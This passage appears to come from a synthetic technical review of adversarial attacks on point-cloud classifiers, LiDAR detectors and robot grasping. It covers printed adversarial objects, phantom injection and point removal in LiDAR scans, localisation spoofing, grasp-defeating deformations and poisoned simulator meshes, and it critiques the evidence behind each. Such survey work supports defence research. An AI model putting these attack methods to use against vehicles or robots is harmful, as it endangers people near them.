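| 0.845 | Average in Tan and Kotthaus's one-point attack | 2.1 m | 5.1 cm |

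Whether a sensor can register such changes depends on its noise. If, for illustration, measured distances scatter by 2 cm in a car's LiDAR and by 1 mm in a close-range scanner, the noise is 0.008 on the scaled car model and 0.017 on the scaled cup model. A displacement of 0.01 is barely larger than the noise on the car and smaller than the noise on the cup. SCP's typical displacement clearly exceeds the noise on both, but on a real car it would be a dent or bump of more than 20 cm.

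A shift is easier to detect when many neighbouring points share it. Suppose 25 points on the cup all move outwards by 0.6 mm, and the scanner's errors are independent. The average of the 25 errors has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2 mm, a third of the shift. A network that combines neighbouring points could therefore respond to a smooth bulge even though each point's displacement is smaller than the noise. If the 25 points instead move inwards or outwards at random, averaging reduces the perturbation along with the noise.

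### Printed objects

The physical test in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* used a version of GeoA³ that projects each point's movement onto the normal, because the perturbation has to change the surface. Wen and colleagues first tested the altered surfaces digitally by attacking clouds of 10,000 points, reconstructing a mesh from each result and sampling new points from the mesh. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded, alongside an earlier attack by Tsai and colleagues.

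| Network | Tsai and colleagues | GeoA³, surface version |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14.78% | 19.65% |
| PointNet++ | 6.24% | 11.20% |
| DGCNN | 4.17% | 8.24% |

At least four fifths of the attacks thus failed before printing. Wen and colleagues then chose 15 of the successful meshes, printed them and scanned the prints, and 11 (73%) still fooled PointNet. With so few objects, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 89%. Testing only meshes that had already succeeded matters even more. If the 15 were typical of those meshes, an attack on a randomly chosen object would have about a 14% chance of still working after printing and scanning (0.1965 × 11/15).

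Liu and colleagues also had physical objects in mind when they designed attacks that deform shapes, but they tested them only digitally. One attack moves points along the gradient, estimates the new surface and spreads 500 of the less important points evenly over it. Another attaches 100 thin sticks to the object. The third uses 30 "sinks", which attract the points around them. If a sink starts at $s_j^0$ and moves to $s_j$, a point $p$ moves to

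$$p' = p + \tanh\Big(\sum_j (s_j-p)\,e^{-\|s_j^0-p\|^2/w^2}\Big),$$

where $w$ is seven times the average distance between nearest neighbours and tanh limits the movement along each axis.

Suppose a single sink rises 0.2 above a flat panel and $w$ is 0.28. The point directly below it rises by 0.197. A point 0.28 away rises by only 0.073 but slides 0.103 towards the sink. The formula draws nearby points inwards even if the sink doesn't move. A scan of the printed object would preserve the bump but undo much of this inward movement.

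Liu and colleagues used defences to imitate the processing that follows a real scan. The next table shows attack success rates after an outlier filter. The middle column gives the highest rate among three attacks that move points individually, and the last column gives the range across the three shape attacks.

| Network | Best point-wise attack | Shape attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 56.9% | 81.6–86.8% |
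| PointNet++ | 62.9% | 79.1–87.3% |
| DGCNN | 46.8% | 66.9–85.5% |

The shape attacks survive the filter much better, but their deformations are plainly visible. Liu and colleagues doubt that a physical attack can be both effective and imperceptible, because processing easily removes small, scattered changes. The filter does not simulate the loss of an object's hidden far side or the new sampling of its surface, so the success rates in the table are weak evidence of how well printed versions would work.

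According to *Hide in Thicket*, printing and scanning remove outliers or turn them into conspicuous lumps. They also cancel the effect of rigid motions and of point movements that leave the shape unchanged. For example, an attack that fools the network partly by turning the whole object a few degrees loses that part of its effect once someone puts the printed object down in another position.

HiT-ADV therefore tries to avoid relying on these changes. Before each step, it looks for the rotation, shift and change of scale $T$ that weaken the attack most, then improves the attack under that transformation. Apart from the distortion penalty, it solves

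$$\min_{\Delta}\;\max_{T}\; L\big(T(P+\Delta)\big).$$

It also adds points and then selects a new, evenly spread subset at each step, so the attack cannot depend on one particular sampling. The reasoning is sound, but the physical evidence is pictures of objects that fooled the network after printing and scanning, and the paper gives no sample size or success rate for these objects.

For SCP's physical test, Tang and colleagues restricted the selection to points close together. They printed the changed region as a patch and attached it to a printed copy of the clean object. PointNet correctly classified scans of the clean copies but misclassified scans of the patched ones. The clean copies are a valuable control because printing and scanning alone could cause mistakes. But again the results are examples in a single figure, with no count of objects or success rate.

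Unlike the digital attack, an attached patch can only add material, so it can move the surface outwards but not inwards. Its points must also lie close together, which rules out most of the subsets that digital SCP could choose, and the published 100% success rate does not apply to this restricted version.

### False signals and deceptive objects on the road

Spoofers can add points to a LiDAR scan or remove them. According to the summary by Zhang and colleagues, the number of points researchers could inject rose from 140 in a 2020 study to 4,200 in 2023 and 16,000 in 2025. Removing points can be simpler. The attack in *You Can't See Me* (2022) removes real points before the perception software receives them, and needs neither knowledge of that software nor fine control over individual points.

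Newer LiDAR sensors randomise the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable signature, so a false pulse is less likely to match. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, reports that these features make it harder to inject a chosen pattern, but that object removal remains practical.

Most spoofing tests used older versions of detectors, the networks that find vehicles and other objects in a scan. ATLAS tests nine newer detectors on 195 simulated attack sequences, each about 20 seconds long and built from real Waymo drives. Zhang and colleagues inject a phantom car by inserting a recorded car into the scan and applying the occlusion rules to each ray. They remove a real car by deleting points around it at rates taken from earlier hardware experiments.

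The table shows five of the detectors. Accuracy is mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, on unaltered scans. The phantom column gives results for the densest phantom at a fixed place on the road, and the last column for an attack that deletes 90% of the points in a wide sector.

| Detector | Scans used at once | Accuracy | Phantom car detected | Real car missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
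| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors resist removal better but are more vulnerable to injection. But the number of scans seems to matter more than accuracy. DSVT is almost as accurate as MSF-8f but reports far fewer phantoms, and giving CenterPoint four scans instead of one raises its phantom rate from 32% to 45%.

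They suspect a common training method, in which software copies objects from one scan and pastes them into another. Detectors trained this way may learn to accept inserted objects. In support, they report that adding a memory module to one detector reduced the share of missed cars from 86.8% to 82.3% in the widest removal attack, but raised the phantom rate in five of six injection settings. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it. Training the same detectors with and without pasted objects would test it more directly.

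These failures may not show up in an average score. CenterPoint's accuracy falls only from 65.7 to 65.2 in the setting where it detects 32% of the phantoms, because one false car adds little to the errors over a whole scene, even though it may be the only detection that matters to the vehicle carrying the sensor. The results come entirely from simulation, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests with real spoofing hardware to future work.

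Objects in the scene can mislead a LiDAR without any false signal. Liu and colleagues describe an early attack by Cao and colleagues that computed gradients through a simulated LiDAR and used them to deform a simple box into an adversarial object. The deformations were large and noticeable. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors instead. Its road tests covered one family of spinning LiDARs, in dry weather and at low speed. The proposed countermeasures include thermal camera checks and anomaly detection software, but neither has yet been fully tested in a working vehicle.

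Other attacks target localisation, which tells a vehicle or robot where it is. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) hides key regions of the surroundings from the scan and requires no access to the sensor. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) spoofed a LiDAR mounted with a motion sensor, much as on a mobile robot, and recorded the data. It then ran three programs that estimate position while building a map, and compared the paths with those from runs without an attack. The attack succeeded nearly every time against all three. The experiment showed severe errors in the estimated position, but not how a moving robot would respond to them.

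*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces the steps between a false reading and an accident. A removal attack leads to a collision only if the vehicle relies mainly on its LiDAR when combining sensor data, the attack continues long enough at close range, and the planning software then makes the wrong choice. A localisation error can instead make the vehicle drift or leave the road.

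### A wrong label and a wrong action

A robot can act correctly on a wrong label. If a network mistakes a cup for a bowl, the gripper may still close on it safely, and a vehicle should still brake for a car that it misclassifies as a lorry. A robot can also fail when the label is correct. A gripper that opens to 8.5 cm has 2.5 mm of clearance on each side of an 8 cm cup, so if the robot recognises the cup but estimates its position 3 mm too far to one side, a finger hits it. The success rate of a classification attack counts wrong labels, so it doesn't measure whether the robot's action fails.

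*AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) deforms an object so that a particular grasp fails, without attacking a network. The deformation makes the object harder to lift or less stable in the grip, and a smoothness penalty limits it.

A small tilt of the surface can be enough. A finger that presses with normal force $N$ can hold a sideways force of at most $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. With the value of 0.6 that Wang and colleagues use, two fingers pressing on the vertical sides of a 1 kg object need about 8.2 N each to hold its weight. If both sides lean inwards towards the top by an angle $\alpha$, pressing also pushes the object down, and the required force becomes

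$$F = \frac{mg}{2}\cdot\frac{1+\mu\tan\alpha}{\mu-\tan\alpha}.$$

It rises to 12.8 N at 10 degrees and 25 N at 20 degrees. Tilting a 2 cm wide contact area by 10 degrees moves its edges by less than 2 mm, so a change that barely affects the Chamfer distance can make a firm grasp slip.

Wang and colleagues tested 20 objects in a physics simulator, using grasps that had lifted the originals successfully. The results were mixed:

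| Gripper | Objects that needed more force to lift | Objects that resisted less outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Two fingers | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Three fingers | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

They also printed two of the objects, a lotion bottle and a soup can, and weighted them to 1 kg. A real two-finger gripper lifted both originals and dropped both deformed versions. In simulation, the original bottle needed 27.9 N and the deformed one 32.8 N, and the real gripper applied up to 30 N. The original can needed 16.2 N in simulation and the deformed one 32.0 N, and the real gripper applied 20 N. The real results agree with the simulation, but a firmer grip might have held all four objects. The attack also assumes that the robot keeps the old grasp, but a robot that scanned the deformed object first might choose a better one.

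PointNetGPD, a network that judges grasps from the local shape of the point cloud, did not accurately assess grasps on the deformed objects, and most of these grasps failed in simulation. Wang and colleagues also show that another network, GraspNet, gave a high score to a grasp that failed and a low score to one that succeeded. An attack that lowers a grasp's predicted score therefore may not make the robot drop the object. Testing grasps physically, or at least in simulation, is safer than relying on the score alone.

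Many robots learn in simulators, so an attack can also corrupt their behaviour before they use a real sensor. Simulators compute contacts from a simplified shape called a collision mesh. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) alters this mesh so that the control network learns to handle a shape that the real object does not have. For the attack to go unnoticed, the trained network must still do well in the altered simulation. The attack worsened performance on every object tested, by varying amounts. When one network learned to handle five objects, the damage fell mainly on the targeted object, so a good average over all five could hide it.

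*Beyond the Patch* (2026) attacks a robot arm's actions directly, with full access to its control network. It optimises an object's texture so that the arm fails to reach its target as the viewpoint changes. However, the network takes camera images as input, and a texture that leaves the object's shape unchanged would not alter the coordinates in an ideal scan. None of the manipulation studies described here attacks a network that turns point clouds directly into movements. A study of this kind could give the robot clean and altered objects, have it rescan them as it moves, and count how often it completes the task.
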